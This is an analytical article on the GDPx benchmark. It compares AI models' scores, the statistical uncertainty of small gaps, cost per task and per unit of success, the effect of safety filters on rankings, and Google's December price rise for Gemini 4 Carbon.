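SemiAnalysis also published a ranking that leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment. GPT-6 Astra ranks first, and GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 move above Carbon, according to HelenTech's Japanese news report *Gemini 4 Carbon、GDPx ベンチマークで 2 位。1 タスクあたりのコストは 16 ドル強*. TecStudio gives the same order. Neither report gives a position for Opus 5.5, but the published scores narrow the possibilities.

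The 11 domains have equal weight, so multiplying a model's score by 11 gives the sum of its domain grades. The sums are 132 for Opus 5.5, 120 for Carbon, 106 for GPT-6 Astra, 92 for GPT 6.1 Sol and 90 for Sonnet 5.5. Removing the three domains subtracts a model's grades in them from its sum.

Before the three domains where filters interfere are counted, Opus 5.5 is 26 points behind GPT-6 Astra, but it is ahead on the main leaderboard. Its whole lead therefore comes from those domains, where it must have earned at least 26 more points than GPT-6 Astra, or an average of about 9 more in each. Opus 5.5's own filters can't have blocked everything, and GPT-6 Astra's may have been stricter. SemiAnalysis may also have sent blocked requests to a second model. Artificial Analysis labels many of its Claude results "Default Fallback", which apparently refers to an arrangement of this kind.

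Sonnet 5.5 could overtake Opus 5.5 only if Opus 5.5 had earned about 42 points more than Sonnet 5.5 across the three domains, an average of 14 per domain, in fields where Anthropic's filters limit both models. GPT 6.1 Sol could overtake it only if Opus 5.5 had led by about 40 points in those domains. Both are possible, but it seems most likely that Opus 5.5 came second, behind GPT-6 Astra. TecStudio describes GPT-6 Astra as "followed by" GPT 6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5, which could mean that Opus 5.5 came fourth or lower, or could just be a list of the models that passed Carbon.

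Opus 5.5 very probably stayed ahead of Carbon across the other eight domains. To fall behind there, it would have had to outscore Carbon by more than 12 points in total across the three domains. Carbon beat it in two of those, so Opus 5.5's lead in alignment would have had to exceed 12 points plus its losses in the other two. If the two models had the same total in the three domains, Opus 5.5 would lead by an average of 1.5 points across the other eight. If Carbon's total in the three were 10 points higher, that average lead would be 2.8 points.

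The change affects Carbon more, dropping it from second place to fifth at best if Opus 5.5 is still above it. Sonnet 5.5 was 30 points behind Carbon and now ranks above it, so Carbon must have earned at least 30 more points than Sonnet 5.5 in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. That leaves Carbon with at most 90 of its 120 points in the remaining domains, an average of at most about 11.3%.

### Whether a blocked task should count

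Kan and colleagues think a reasonable person could defend either ranking. In their November follow-up, they note that classifiers do limit what a model can do for customers in cybersecurity and biology, but that it feels unfair to rate a model as less intelligent because of a task it wasn't allowed to attempt.

For someone choosing a product, a blocked task counts as a failure. A biotechnology company that can't get an analysis from Opus 5.5 doesn't benefit from the model's ability to do it. For such a buyer, Carbon's points in biology count as much as any others, whatever the reason for them.

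But customers don't all face the same filters. Anthropic's program for security professionals has three tiers of access, and members who qualify get Opus 5.5 with less blocking. A security firm in the program might find Opus 5.5 much better at cybersecurity than its GDPx result indicates. The public leaderboard is closer to what a firm outside the program would experience.

People who follow AI progress have a different reason to care about ability. A developer can loosen a filter in an afternoon, and the score would then jump even though the model hadn't changed. The filtered score could also falsely reassure people worried about misuse, who care about what the model could do if the filter failed. The score goes down when a filter stops a harmless task, but GDPx gives no credit for stopping a dangerous one.

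Leaving out three domains is a crude way to measure ability, though. The classifiers intervene only sometimes, so the shorter ranking drops tasks in those domains that they didn't affect. It also can't fully separate the classifiers' effects from the model's own behavior. Kan and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, has weaker classifiers than GPT-6 Astra but refuses some of the tasks that the old classifiers blocked. A customer gets no answer in either case, and it isn't obvious that only the refusal reflects the model's intelligence.

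SemiAnalysis was pleased that the shorter ranking agreed with its staff's impressions of the models, but this is a weak reason to prefer that ranking. The staff know the models mostly from their daily work, much of which is coding, and that is not a good basis for judging them in chip design or materials science.

The full ranking is the better default for buyers without special access, because it describes the products they can use. It would be more useful if SemiAnalysis also reported the share of attempts that a filter stopped, so that readers could see whether Opus 5.5 lost points in biology because it made mistakes or because a filter stopped it.

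### How much a gap of 1.1 points means

A 1.1-point lead averaged over 11 domains is equivalent to a 12.1-point lead in one of them. Each domain has about 19 tasks, so finishing two or three more tasks in a single domain could produce this lead. The difference is about seven successes out of 618 attempts.

Luck could easily produce a difference of this size. Each model faced 206 tasks, and another 206 of the same kind would have suited some models better and others worse. The standard error measures how far a score typically lands from the one that a model would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. A rough estimate for GDPx is possible with a few simplifying assumptions. Finance and legal contribute nothing, the other nine domains have 19 tasks each, and a model has a 15% chance of success on every task, with no partial credit. Such a model would score 12.3%, close to Opus 5.5's actual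 result. With one attempt per task, its standard error is:

*standard error = (1/11) × √(9 × 0.15 × 0.85 / 19) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points*

A score lands within two standard errors of its long-run value about 95% of the time, so Opus 5.5, which scored 12.0%, could have a long-run score from about 7.6% to 16.4%. The difference between two models' scores is even less certain because both scores vary. If Opus 5.5 and Carbon had attempted separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 3.2 points, almost three times the 1.1-point gap between them.

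GDPx does better than this for two reasons, which Evan Miller of Anthropic explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of AI benchmarks.

GDPx averages three attempts at each task. If a model can do a task half the time, a single attempt scores it 0 or 1, and the average of three is usually closer to its true success rate. Repeating attempts doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of tasks, however. If a model always solves a certain task, the second and third attempts add no information. The benefit of repeating therefore depends on how much of the variation comes from luck within a task rather than differences between tasks. If the split is even, three attempts reduce the standard error of each score from 2.2 points to 1.8.

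The other is that both models attempted the same tasks. A set that happens to be unusually hard lowers both scores, and much of that effect disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. The standard error of the difference is:

*√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)*

Here *SE₁* and *SE₂* are the standard errors of the two scores, and *r* is the correlation between the models' grades across tasks within a domain. It is 1 if the grades rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. SemiAnalysis would need the grades for each task to calculate it, so the values below are assumptions:

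| Assumptions | Standard error of each score | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, separate tasks | 2.2 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Three attempts, separate tasks | 1.8 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| Three attempts, same tasks, correlation 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Three attempts, same tasks, correlation 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Even under the most favorable assumptions, the gap would have to be about two and a half times as large to pass the usual test of statistical significance. With a correlation of 0.5, the results are compatible with anything from a 2.5-point lead for Carbon to a 4.7-point lead for Opus 5.5. The true correlation might be lower in the three domains with filters, because whether a filter blocks Opus 5.5 has little to do with how hard the task is for Carbon.

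The result still gives someone with no earlier opinion about the two models reason to think there is roughly a 73% chance that Opus 5.5 is better at work of this kind. But if SemiAnalysis ran both models again on the same 206 tasks, Carbon would come out ahead about a quarter of the time. GDPx would need around 2,200 tasks for a gap of 1.1 points to just reach the 95% threshold.

Larger gaps are more reliable. Under the same assumptions, Opus 5.5's 4.7-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon is clearly more than luck, while its 3.5-point lead over Fable 5.1 falls just short of the threshold. Its 2.4-point lead over GPT-6 Astra could easily be chance.

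The domain results are much less certain than the overall scores. With a correlation of 0.5, one model would have to beat another by about 13 points in a 19-task domain for luck to be an unlikely explanation. Carbon's narrow win in software engineering is therefore almost no evidence about which model writes better code. Opus 5.5's three wins may be stronger evidence, depending on the margins. The best of 20 models in any one domain was also probably somewhat lucky there, and would tend to do slightly worse on new tasks.

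These figures could be too high or too low. Partial credit varies less than all-or-nothing grades with the same average, which would make the real standard errors smaller. Related tasks would make them larger. If a partner built five tasks around the same circuit, a model that misunderstands the circuit may fail all five, so they provide less evidence than five independent tasks. Miller recommends calculating the error by groups of related tasks. Standard errors don't cover systematic problems such as filters, faulty graders or a harness that suits one model better, and adding tasks doesn't reduce these problems.

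SemiAnalysis gives each GDPx score as a single number without error bars, so Opus 5.5's 12.0% and Carbon's 10.9% look more precise than they are. Other testers do publish error bars. On one leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Fable 5.1 has 1741 ± 18 points and Carbon has 1733 ± 24, so readers can see that the order of the two could easily be reversed.

SemiAnalysis could fix this without revealing its tasks by publishing each model's average grade on each of the 206 tasks, identified only by number, domain and partner. Anyone could then subtract Carbon's grade from Opus 5.5's on each task and calculate the uncertainty of the difference without guessing the correlation.

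## The first cost figures, about $51 against $16 per task

On the first GDPx leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $51 per task, Gemini 4 Carbon just over $16, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about $54. According to HelenTech, the figures come from a ranking that SemiAnalysis posted on X with a cost beside each score. The technology site 9to5Google reported the amounts on November 2, and both HelenTech and TecStudio credit its article. These reports all repeat a single measurement, which outsiders can't check without the tasks.

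Chance matters less for the costs than for the scores. An agent's costs can vary a lot from task to task. But even if the standard deviation of Opus 5.5's costs were as large as their average, the standard error of that average over 206 tasks would be about $3.60. Its long-run average cost per task would then probably be between $44 and $58. The $35 gap between Opus 5.5 and Carbon is far too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the $3 gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

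### The cost chart and the frontier

On the benchmark's website, Kan and colleagues plot each model's score against its average cost per task. The cost axis is logarithmic, so the step from $1 to $2 is as wide as the step from $10 to $20. This keeps the cheap models from crowding together at the left edge, but it also makes the cost gap between Opus 5.5 and Carbon look smaller. The gap takes up about 30% of the distance between the $1 and $50 marks, compared with about 70% on a linear axis.

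Readers can limit the chart to a single domain or switch the horizontal axis to output tokens. Token counts don't depend on prices, so a temporary discount can't affect that comparison. But the comparison leaves out input tokens, which can account for most of an agent's cost.

The chart shows 19 of the 20 models, leaving out Meta's Muse Wonder Full because it has no public price. Muse Wonder Full scored 9.0%, so it would be on the cost-performance frontier if it cost less than Carbon.

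Opus 5.5 is on the frontier because it has the highest score. Carbon is on it because only Opus 5.5 scores higher, and Opus 5.5 costs three times as much. GPT-6 Astra is not on it because it scores lower and costs more than both.

Kan and colleagues describe the launch frontier as a contest between DeepSeek and OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna at the low end, other OpenAI models in the middle, and Opus 5.5 at the high end. They say Carbon's appearance is worth watching closely. One version of their chart labels only six models, apparently those on the frontier: Opus 5.5, Carbon, GPT 6.1 Sol, GPT 6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash.

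If those six models are the frontier, GPT 6.1 Sol must cost less than Carbon, because it scored lower, at 8.4%. A buyer willing to give up another 2.5 points could therefore pay even less, so TecStudio slightly overstates Carbon's position when it says that no direct competitor offers the same compromise between performance and budget.

The frontier also depends on which domains count. SemiAnalysis's alternative ranking excludes cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and GPT-6 Astra has the highest score in it. That would put GPT-6 Astra on the frontier for the remaining eight domains, whatever it costs. Carbon would not be on that frontier if GPT 6.1 Sol, which scores higher than Carbon in this ranking, is also cheaper in those domains. Carbon's place on the frontier may therefore depend on the three excluded domains, where safety classifiers lower its rivals' scores.

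### Cost per unit of success

The frontier rules out some models but doesn't help a buyer choose among the rest. One way to compare them is to divide the cost per task by the score as a fraction. The result is a rough price for one task's worth of full credit:

| Model | Score | Cost per task | Cost per unit of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | $16 | $147 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.0% | $51 | $425 |
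| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | $54 | $563 |

By this measure, Opus 5.5 costs 2.9 times as much as Carbon. But each extra unit of success from Opus 5.5 costs far more than $425. A customer who moves 100 tasks from Carbon to Opus 5.5 pays $3,500 more and gets 1.1 more units of success, or about $3,200 for each extra unit.

Erol, El, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) developed a similar measure in *Cost-of-Pass*. They divide the cost of one attempt at a problem by the model's chance of solving it, which gives the expected cost of retrying until the model succeeds. A model that costs $10 per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time has a cost-of-pass of $40. If a model never solves the problem, its cost-of-pass is infinite.

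The GDPx calculation pools all the tasks, so $425 isn't the cost of completing any particular one. Suppose a model costs $50 per attempt, always solves one task and never solves another. The pooled figure is $100 per success, but a customer pays $50 for the first result and can't get the second from that model at all. Since the best GDPx score is 12%, many of its tasks are probably like the second one. Erol and colleagues handle such problems by including a human expert among the options, so a problem that no model can solve costs whatever the expert charges.

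The figures in the table depend on several assumptions:

- Partial credit is worth as much as full credit. A unit of success could be one finished task or four tasks that each earned a quarter of the credit. Four circuits that are each a quarter right may be worth nothing to a chip company.
- The cost and the score use the same weights. The score gives each domain an equal share, but the cost may be a plain average over tasks. If chip design, with its three data partners, supplied 44 of the 206 tasks at $120 each and the others cost $32 each, the plain average would be about $51. With equal domain weights it would be $40, and the cost per unit of success would fall to $333.
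- The cost covers one attempt. If SemiAnalysis added up the three attempts at each task, all the dollar figures would be three times too high, though the ratios between models would stay the same.
- The customer's work resembles the whole benchmark. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and legal, but those attempts still cost money. If all domains cost the same on average, leaving out these two would lower the cost per unit to about $348 for Opus 5.5 and $120 for Carbon.

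The cost per task includes the full cost of failed attempts, as a customer's bill would. If grades were all-or-nothing and failures cost as much as successes, $374 of the $425 would pay for failed attempts.

Cost per unit of success also tends to favor cheap, weak models. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash scored 5.4%, so it would beat Carbon by this measure if it cost less than about $7.90 per task. It probably does cost less, since Kan and colleagues place it at the low end of the frontier. But it earns half as much credit as Carbon, and the low cost of its failures may not matter to a customer who needs a difficult circuit designed.

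### When Opus 5.5 is worth the extra money

The better choice depends on how much a success is worth. Subtracting the cost of an attempt from the average value it produces gives the net value per task:

| Value of one unit of success | Net value per task, Opus 5.5 | Net value per task, Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | −$39 | −$5 |
| $1,000 | $69 | $93 |
| $3,182 | $331 | $331 |
| $10,000 | $1,149 | $1,074 |

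Neither model is worth using if a success is worth less than $147. Carbon is the better choice between $147 and about $3,200, and Opus 5.5 is better above that. An expert who charges $150 an hour earns $3,200 in about 21 hours. Some jobs in chip design or drug research take longer than that, so Opus 5.5 could be worth its extra cost in the fields that SemiAnalysis chose.

The break-even point is very rough because it depends on a score gap that could easily be due to chance. If Opus 5.5's true lead were 4.7 points, near the top of the plausible range, each extra unit of success would cost about $745. If Carbon were actually the better model, the extra money would buy no additional success.

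The gap also varies by field. A company that designs chips should care about Opus 5.5's lead in chip design rather than its average lead. With a 10-point lead and the benchmark's average costs, each additional successful task would cost $350. Carbon scored higher in biology, so most customers have no reason to pay for Opus 5.5 there unless it is much cheaper on biology tasks than on the average task.

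Checking the work can cost more than producing it. If an expert has to review every result to find out whether it is usable, and each review costs $100, the total cost per unit of success rises to $1,258 for Opus 5.5 and $1,064 for Carbon, and most of Carbon's advantage disappears. The two models cost the same when a review costs about $331, or a little over two hours at $150 an hour. Above that, Opus 5.5 is cheaper because it needs fewer reviews per unit of success.

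If a program can check the result almost for free, the comparison favors Carbon even more. Three attempts with Carbon cost $48, less than one attempt with Opus 5.5. Under all-or-nothing grading, Carbon's chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is between 10.9%, if it always solves the same tasks, and about 29%, if every task is equally hard for it. Even a small benefit from retrying would put it ahead of Opus 5.5's 12.0%.

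Retrying helps much less when nobody can tell which attempt succeeded. A law firm that gets three different contracts from Carbon, for example, would still have to pay a lawyer to read them. Erol and colleagues tested techniques such as majority voting, in which a model answers several times and the most common answer is used, and found that the gains in accuracy rarely justified the cost.

### A much smaller gap in Artificial Analysis's tests

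Carbon was 69% cheaper than Opus 5.5 on GDPx. Four days earlier, Artificial Analysis had compared the two models at standard prices on the Intelligence Index and found Carbon only 23% cheaper.

The two benchmarks contain different kinds of work. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index of nine tests, only some of which involve agents. In AA-Briefcase, the set of office projects, an agent can take up to 500 steps. HLE-Diamond consists of 1,000 questions that a model answers without tools. A model that answers a single question doesn't keep re-reading a long record of its own work, so an expensive agent's costs have fewer chances to build up on such questions.

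The choice of tasks and settings can greatly affect how models compare on cost. GPT-6 Astra was the cheapest of the three models on the Intelligence Index, at $6.25 per task, but the most expensive on GDPx. The table compares the two costs for each model. It lists Carbon twice because Google was offering a 50% launch discount and SemiAnalysis may have used either the full or the discounted price.

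| Model | Cost per task on GDPx | Cost per task on the Intelligence Index | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $54 | $6.25 | 8.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $51 | $10.04 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if SemiAnalysis used the introductory price | $16 | $3.88 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if SemiAnalysis used the standard price | $16 | $7.76 | 2.1 |

### Which price SemiAnalysis used for Carbon

Unlike Artificial Analysis, SemiAnalysis doesn't say in its free material which price it used for Carbon. The choice of price could account for much of the gap.

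The introductory price fits SemiAnalysis's GDPx figures better than the standard price does. Carbon's cost was 31% of Opus 5.5's on GDPx. On the Intelligence Index, it was 77% at the standard price and would have been 39% at the introductory price. If SemiAnalysis used the introductory price, Carbon's relative cost was only slightly lower on GDPx than on the Intelligence Index, whereas if it used the standard price, the relative cost was lower by a factor of about 2.5.

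GPT-6 Astra's cost relative to Opus 5.5 rose by a factor of 1.7 between the same two benchmarks, which is a reason for caution. If that happened without a price change, a factor of 2.5 for Carbon is surprising but possible.

Testers and journalists could reasonably use either price. The introductory price was what customers with access paid in November. When Carbon became publicly available on November 10, the headline of Franzen's article described it as undercutting Opus 5.5 on API price, which was true only because of the discount. The introductory price was due to expire, so the standard price is more useful for long-term planning.

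Gemini 4 Argon, an older model in the same family, has the same standard price as Carbon. HelenTech reports that Argon cost slightly less than Carbon on GDPx, and it was also slightly cheaper on the Intelligence Index, at $7.68. This suggests that SemiAnalysis treated the two Google models alike, but it could have applied a discount to both or to neither.

The chart's output-token view might show which price SemiAnalysis used for Carbon. At the standard price of $20 per million, 800,000 output tokens cost $16, which is about the reported total per task. If Carbon used well over 800,000, SemiAnalysis must have used the introductory price, because the output alone would otherwise cost more than that total. If Carbon used fewer, either price is possible, because input and cached tokens could account for the rest.

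The answer makes a large difference to the comparison:

| | If the $16 is at the introductory price | If the $16 is at the standard price |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon's cost per task at the standard price | $32 | $16 |
| Opus 5.5's cost as a multiple of Carbon's | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Carbon's cost per unit of success | $294 | $147 |
| Price of each extra unit of success from Opus 5.5 | about $1,700 | about $3,200 |

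Carbon is cheaper than Opus 5.5 in both cases, and no other model scoring at least 10.9% cost less than Carbon at launch, so it would have stayed on the frontier alongside Opus 5.5. If cost per task determines what a provider can charge, as SemiAnalysis argued in April, Google had room to charge the standard price, since even at $32 per task Carbon would cost more than a third less than Opus 5.5.

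The introductory price is the moderately more likely explanation. SemiAnalysis could settle the question by adding the price list and its date to the chart.

### Other reasons for the gap

The discount can't explain the whole cost gap. Even if SemiAnalysis used it, Opus 5.5 cost 1.6 times as much as Carbon at equal token prices, compared with 1.3 times on the Intelligence Index. Several features of long agent tasks could widen the gap, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

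Task length is probably one of them, because an agent's cost grows faster than its number of steps. The hypothetical agent in the earlier price example would reach $16 after about 157 steps at standard prices and $51 after about 312. Opus 5.5 could therefore cost more than three times as much as Carbon with only twice as many steps. If Carbon's $16 is at the introductory price, the same agent would take about 238 steps to reach it, and Opus 5.5 would need only 31% more. A real harness would probably shorten such a long record, which would weaken the effect.

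Caching could matter just as much, because the bill rises quickly when the provider can't find the earlier text in its cache. Suppose two models each take 157 steps at standard prices. If all the text that one model re-reads is in the cache, its attempt costs $16. If 18% of the text that the other re-reads is billed at the full input price, its attempt costs about $51. Long waits for simulations would make such cache misses more likely.

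Artificial Analysis reduces the effect of accidents like these by combining token counts from the providers with continuing measurements of how often each model's text is in the cache, rather than relying on the rate during one test. This gives a better estimate of a typical customer's cost. SemiAnalysis may have used its actual bills or calculated the cost from public prices, and the two methods could give quite different results for the same attempts.

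Reasoning effort is another possible cause. If SemiAnalysis ran Opus 5.5 at max effort, as Artificial Analysis did, $51 is the cost at the model's most expensive ordinary setting, three levels above the default. At medium effort, the model might lose a point or two and cost far less. The cost chart plots each model only once, so readers can't tell whether a cheaper setting of Opus 5.5 would compete directly with Carbon. Plotting each model at several effort levels would be more informative, but SemiAnalysis would have to pay for 618 attempts at each level. At $51 per attempt, that is about $31,500 for Opus 5.5.

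Models may also differ in how soon they stop working on a task. They miss most of the credit on GDPx, so what a model spends on tasks it fails has a large effect on its average cost. Suppose every task were graded pass or fail and Opus 5.5 spent half as much on each failed attempt. Its cost per task would drop from $51 to about $29 and its score would stay the same. Carbon may simply submit poor answers sooner. That would save customers money on tasks it would fail anyway, but it could also make Carbon fail some tasks it would have solved by working longer.

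The harness can affect this behavior. In AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis gives agents a tool for abandoning a task they conclude is impossible, and tells them not to use it just because the work is difficult. Without such a tool, a persistent model might keep working until it reaches a limit. Unusual persistence could explain GPT-6 Astra's high cost on GDPx, but this is only a guess.

Safety classifiers probably have the opposite effect, because when a filter ends an attempt early, the model scores nothing but also stops using tokens, which lowers its average cost. If filters had stopped half of Opus 5.5's attempts in cybersecurity, biology and alignment before they cost much, its remaining attempts would average about $59, assuming all domains were equally large and expensive. A customer whose work never triggers the filters might therefore pay more per task than the leaderboard figure.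 The effect would be smaller, or could reverse, if SemiAnalysis's harness retried blocked requests or sent them to another model and included the cost.

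## November 10 to December, a public release, a price rise and stronger rivals

Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to the public on November 10, nine days after SemiAnalysis launched GDPx. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers. Developers could use the paid API at the introductory price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Consumers needed a Google AI Ultra subscription, which costs $99.99 a month in the US, or $199.99 with higher usage limits.

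Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 the day before, and Franzen reports that it soon took first place on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, where Carbon had debuted at the top. Carbon's advantage was its token price, which for the rest of November was a quarter of Fable 5.2's and half of Opus 5.5's.

### The price rise on December 1

According to EconoTimes' *Google Sets Gemini 4 Carbon API Rates at $4 and $20* (2026), Google announced on November 10 that standard rates would be $4 and $20 from December 1. *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026), published on December 1, reported that the new rates had taken effect and that the price of cached input had also doubled, from $0.10 to $0.20. The report appeared on Paktechstan, a small technology site, but it matches the schedule Google had published in advance. It also lists Opus 5.5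 at $4 and $20, the same as in October.

When every rate doubles, the bill for the same work doubles, whatever the mix of tokens. Faisal suggests that the rise increases bills by more than the headline rates imply because Google bills a model's reasoning as output. That helps explain why Carbon's bills are high, but it doesn't change the size of the increase.

The average GDPx task should therefore still cost about $51 with Opus 5.5. Carbon's cost depends on which price SemiAnalysis used for its original figure of $16:

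| | If the $16 is at the introductory price | If the $16 is at the standard price |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon's cost per task for a November customer | $16 | $8 |
| Carbon's cost per task for a December customer | $32 | $16 |
| Share of Opus 5.5's cost in November | 31% | 16% |
| Share of Opus 5.5's cost in December | 63% | 31% |

The first column is moderately more likely to be correct. If it is, the saving from choosing Carbon fell from $35 to $19 per task on December 1.

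The price rise also weakens the case for running Carbon several times and keeping the best result. Three attempts at $16 each cost less than one with Opus 5.5, but at $32 each, even two cost more.

Some customers may now prefer Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released in mid-November and has kept at $3 for input and $15 for output. Carbon's tokens were a third cheaper than Neon's in November and are now a third more expensive.

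### An early test on production code

*Two Hours of Carbon* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, describes a trial that began the morning after the public release. The model had to make six changes that developers had already made to a company's production code, starting each attempt from a clean copy of the old code. An attempt succeeded if it passed the tests that came with the original change. Carbon made 20 attempts at medium effort, and paddo compared them with earlier results from three other models on the same changes.

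The December figures below double the Google models' costs and leave the Claude models' costs unchanged.

| 20 attempts per model | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that passed every test | 17 | 16 | 13 | 13 |
| Output tokens | 1.82 million | 1.37 million | 450,000 | 494,000 |
| Total cost in November | $60.38 | $57.68 | $60.14 | $38.45 |
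| Total cost from December 1 | $121 | $115 | $60.14 | $38.45 |
| Cost per fully successful attempt from December 1 | $7.10 | $7.21 | $4.63 | $2.96 |

Carbon had the best success rate, but it cost 1.6 times as much as Opus 5.5 even at half the price per token. At December prices it costs 3.1 times as much. On GDPx, by contrast, Opus 5.5 costs either 1.6 or 3.2 times as much as Carbon at equal token prices.

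Reasoning effort may explain much of the reversal. Opus 5.5 wrote about 25,000 output tokens per attempt at medium effort in this test, and 173,000 per task at max effort on the Intelligence Index. Carbon wrote 91,000 at medium here and 123,000 at high on the index. The tasks differed, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of the effort setting, but they are consistent with Opus 5.5 using far fewer tokens at medium than at max, and Carbon using only slightly fewer at medium than at high. That difference would help explain the reversal if SemiAnalysis ran Opus 5.5 at max.

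The difficulty of the tasks could also matter. According to Google's launch post, which paddo quotes, Carbon uses more tokens than Argon to explore, reason and verify its work. Extra verification is mostly wasted when the model gets a repair right the first time, but few GDPx tasks are that easy.

The scores and costs are both imprecise. Carbon ran in Google's Antigravity, while Argon had run in Claude Code. At November prices, Carbon's cost would be $69 instead of $60 if Antigravity counts thinking tokens separately from output.

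Six changes is also a very small sample. All three of Carbon's failures were on one change, which every earlier model had also failed. If Opus 5.5 also attempted that change three times, its other four failures were on the remaining five. One of those five had four attempts in the Argon test, so a single change could account for the whole difference between 17 successes and 13. The test is weak evidence that Carbon is better at programming, but stronger evidence that it can cost more than Opus 5.5, because the difference in token use is so large.

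### Waiting, quotas and checking

Carbon's attempts took 30 minutes on average, and the longest took 46. The GDPx chart doesn't show time, but if Carbon's cost per minute were the same on GDPx, a task that cost $16 at the introductory price would take about two hours and 40 minutes. The actual time is probably shorter, unless the task includes long simulations, because an agent's later steps cost more than its early ones.

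Waiting matters little if the user has other work to do, but it matters more if they have to see one result before giving the next instruction. According to paddo, Artificial Analysis measured 26 minutes per task for Carbon, twice the median for the models it tests, so the slowness is unlikely to be due to one codebase or one busy morning.

Subscribers are instead limited by a usage quota. On the $99.99 plan, paddo ran four sessions in parallel and used up the quota in just over two hours. Thirteen attempts had finished, and the four still running stopped partway through. The quota reset about two hours later, and the remaining seven attempts fit within the next period.

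Those first 17 attempts used about $50 worth of tokens at the introductory price. The same quota would cover about three average GDPx tasks if SemiAnalysis's figure of $16 per task uses that price, or six if it uses the standard price. The subscription could still be good value, because if Google left the quota unchanged in December, each period's quota would be worth about $100 at API prices, roughly the monthly fee. But a firm that needs 50 tasks done by the evening can't rely on the subscription, even if the average cost is low.

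The largest missing cost may be human checking. In paddo's test, a program did the checking almost for free, but few GDPx customers could check a chip layout or a contract that way. Stronger models haven't removed the need for review. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the institute's standard for its own employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of AI capabilities.

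If Carbon's price rise took its cost from $16 to $32 per attempt, the review cost at which the two models break even fell from about $331 to about $156, or roughly one hour of an expert's time. For work that takes longer than that to review, Opus 5.5 is now cheaper overall if its small lead on GDPx is real.

### The leaderboard of November 26

By late November, both models had fallen behind newer ones. Kan and colleagues published an updated GDPx leaderboard on November 26. The table combines its scores with the token prices in early December:

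| Rank | Model | GDPx score | Input and output price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 19.3% | $8 and $40 |
| 2 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 16.4% | $8 and $40 |
| 3 or 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.0% | $4 and $20 |
| 5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | $4 and $20 |
| 6 | Gemini 4 Neon | 10.1% | $3 and $15 |

The position of Opus 5.5 is inferred. Kan and colleagues call Carbon the best model from any company other than OpenAI and Anthropic, so models from those two companies hold the top four places. Opus 5.5 must be one of them if its launch score still stands. The remaining place must belong to a newer model, because no other OpenAI or Anthropic model had scored above 10.9% at launch. This is most likely GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model that OpenAI released alongside GPT-6.2 Astra.

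GPT-6.2 Astra leads Opus 5.5 by 7.3 points. Under the assumptions used earlier for the launch scores, a gap of about 4 points or more is unlikely to be chance, so this lead is fairly secure. Astra's 2.9-point lead over Fable 5.2 could still be chance, and Carbon's 0.8-point lead over Neon is almost no evidence that Carbon performs better.

The new model scored twice as high on GDPx as GPT-6 Astra did at launch (9.6%). On the Intelligence Index, it improved by only 5 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Weaker safety classifiers may have helped on GDPx, but they can't easily explain the whole increase, because the three domains where they interfere would have had to improve by about 36 points each.

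OpenAI's training methods could be part of the answer. Kan and colleagues believe that the company used reinforcement learning very heavily on its latest models. Some of GDPx's data partners sell environments for this kind of training, though there is no evidence that OpenAI bought any from them.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model overall, is still not the best in every field. Kan and colleagues describe it as bad at software engineering. Neon now ranks first in biology, where Carbon ranked first when it launched. Kan and colleagues attribute Neon's result mostly to refusals by the OpenAI and Anthropic models, and they explained Carbon's earlier win in much the same way.

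They also conclude that Google's models are "decisively behind" those of both rivals in nearly every domain. That description is reasonable for the gap with GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, but too strong for Opus 5.5, which still leads Carbon by only 1.1 points overall and trailed it in three domains at launch.

### How both models left the frontier

At launch, Opus 5.5 and Carbon were both on the cost-performance frontier. Kan and colleagues report that by November 26, OpenAI models made up all of the frontier except its lowest end, where DeepSeek 4.1 Flash remained. Opus 5.5 and Carbon were each matched or beaten on both score and cost by an OpenAI model.

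GPT-6.2 Astra probably displaced Opus 5.5. Astra's predecessor cost about $54 per task. For Astra, OpenAI cut the price of input and output tokens by 20% and of cached input by 60%, from $1.00 to $0.40 per million. If Astra used as many tokens as its predecessor, it would cost between $22 and $43 per task, depending on how much of the bill came from cached input. That would be less than Opus 5.5 costs per task, even though Astra's prices are twice as high for every kind of token.

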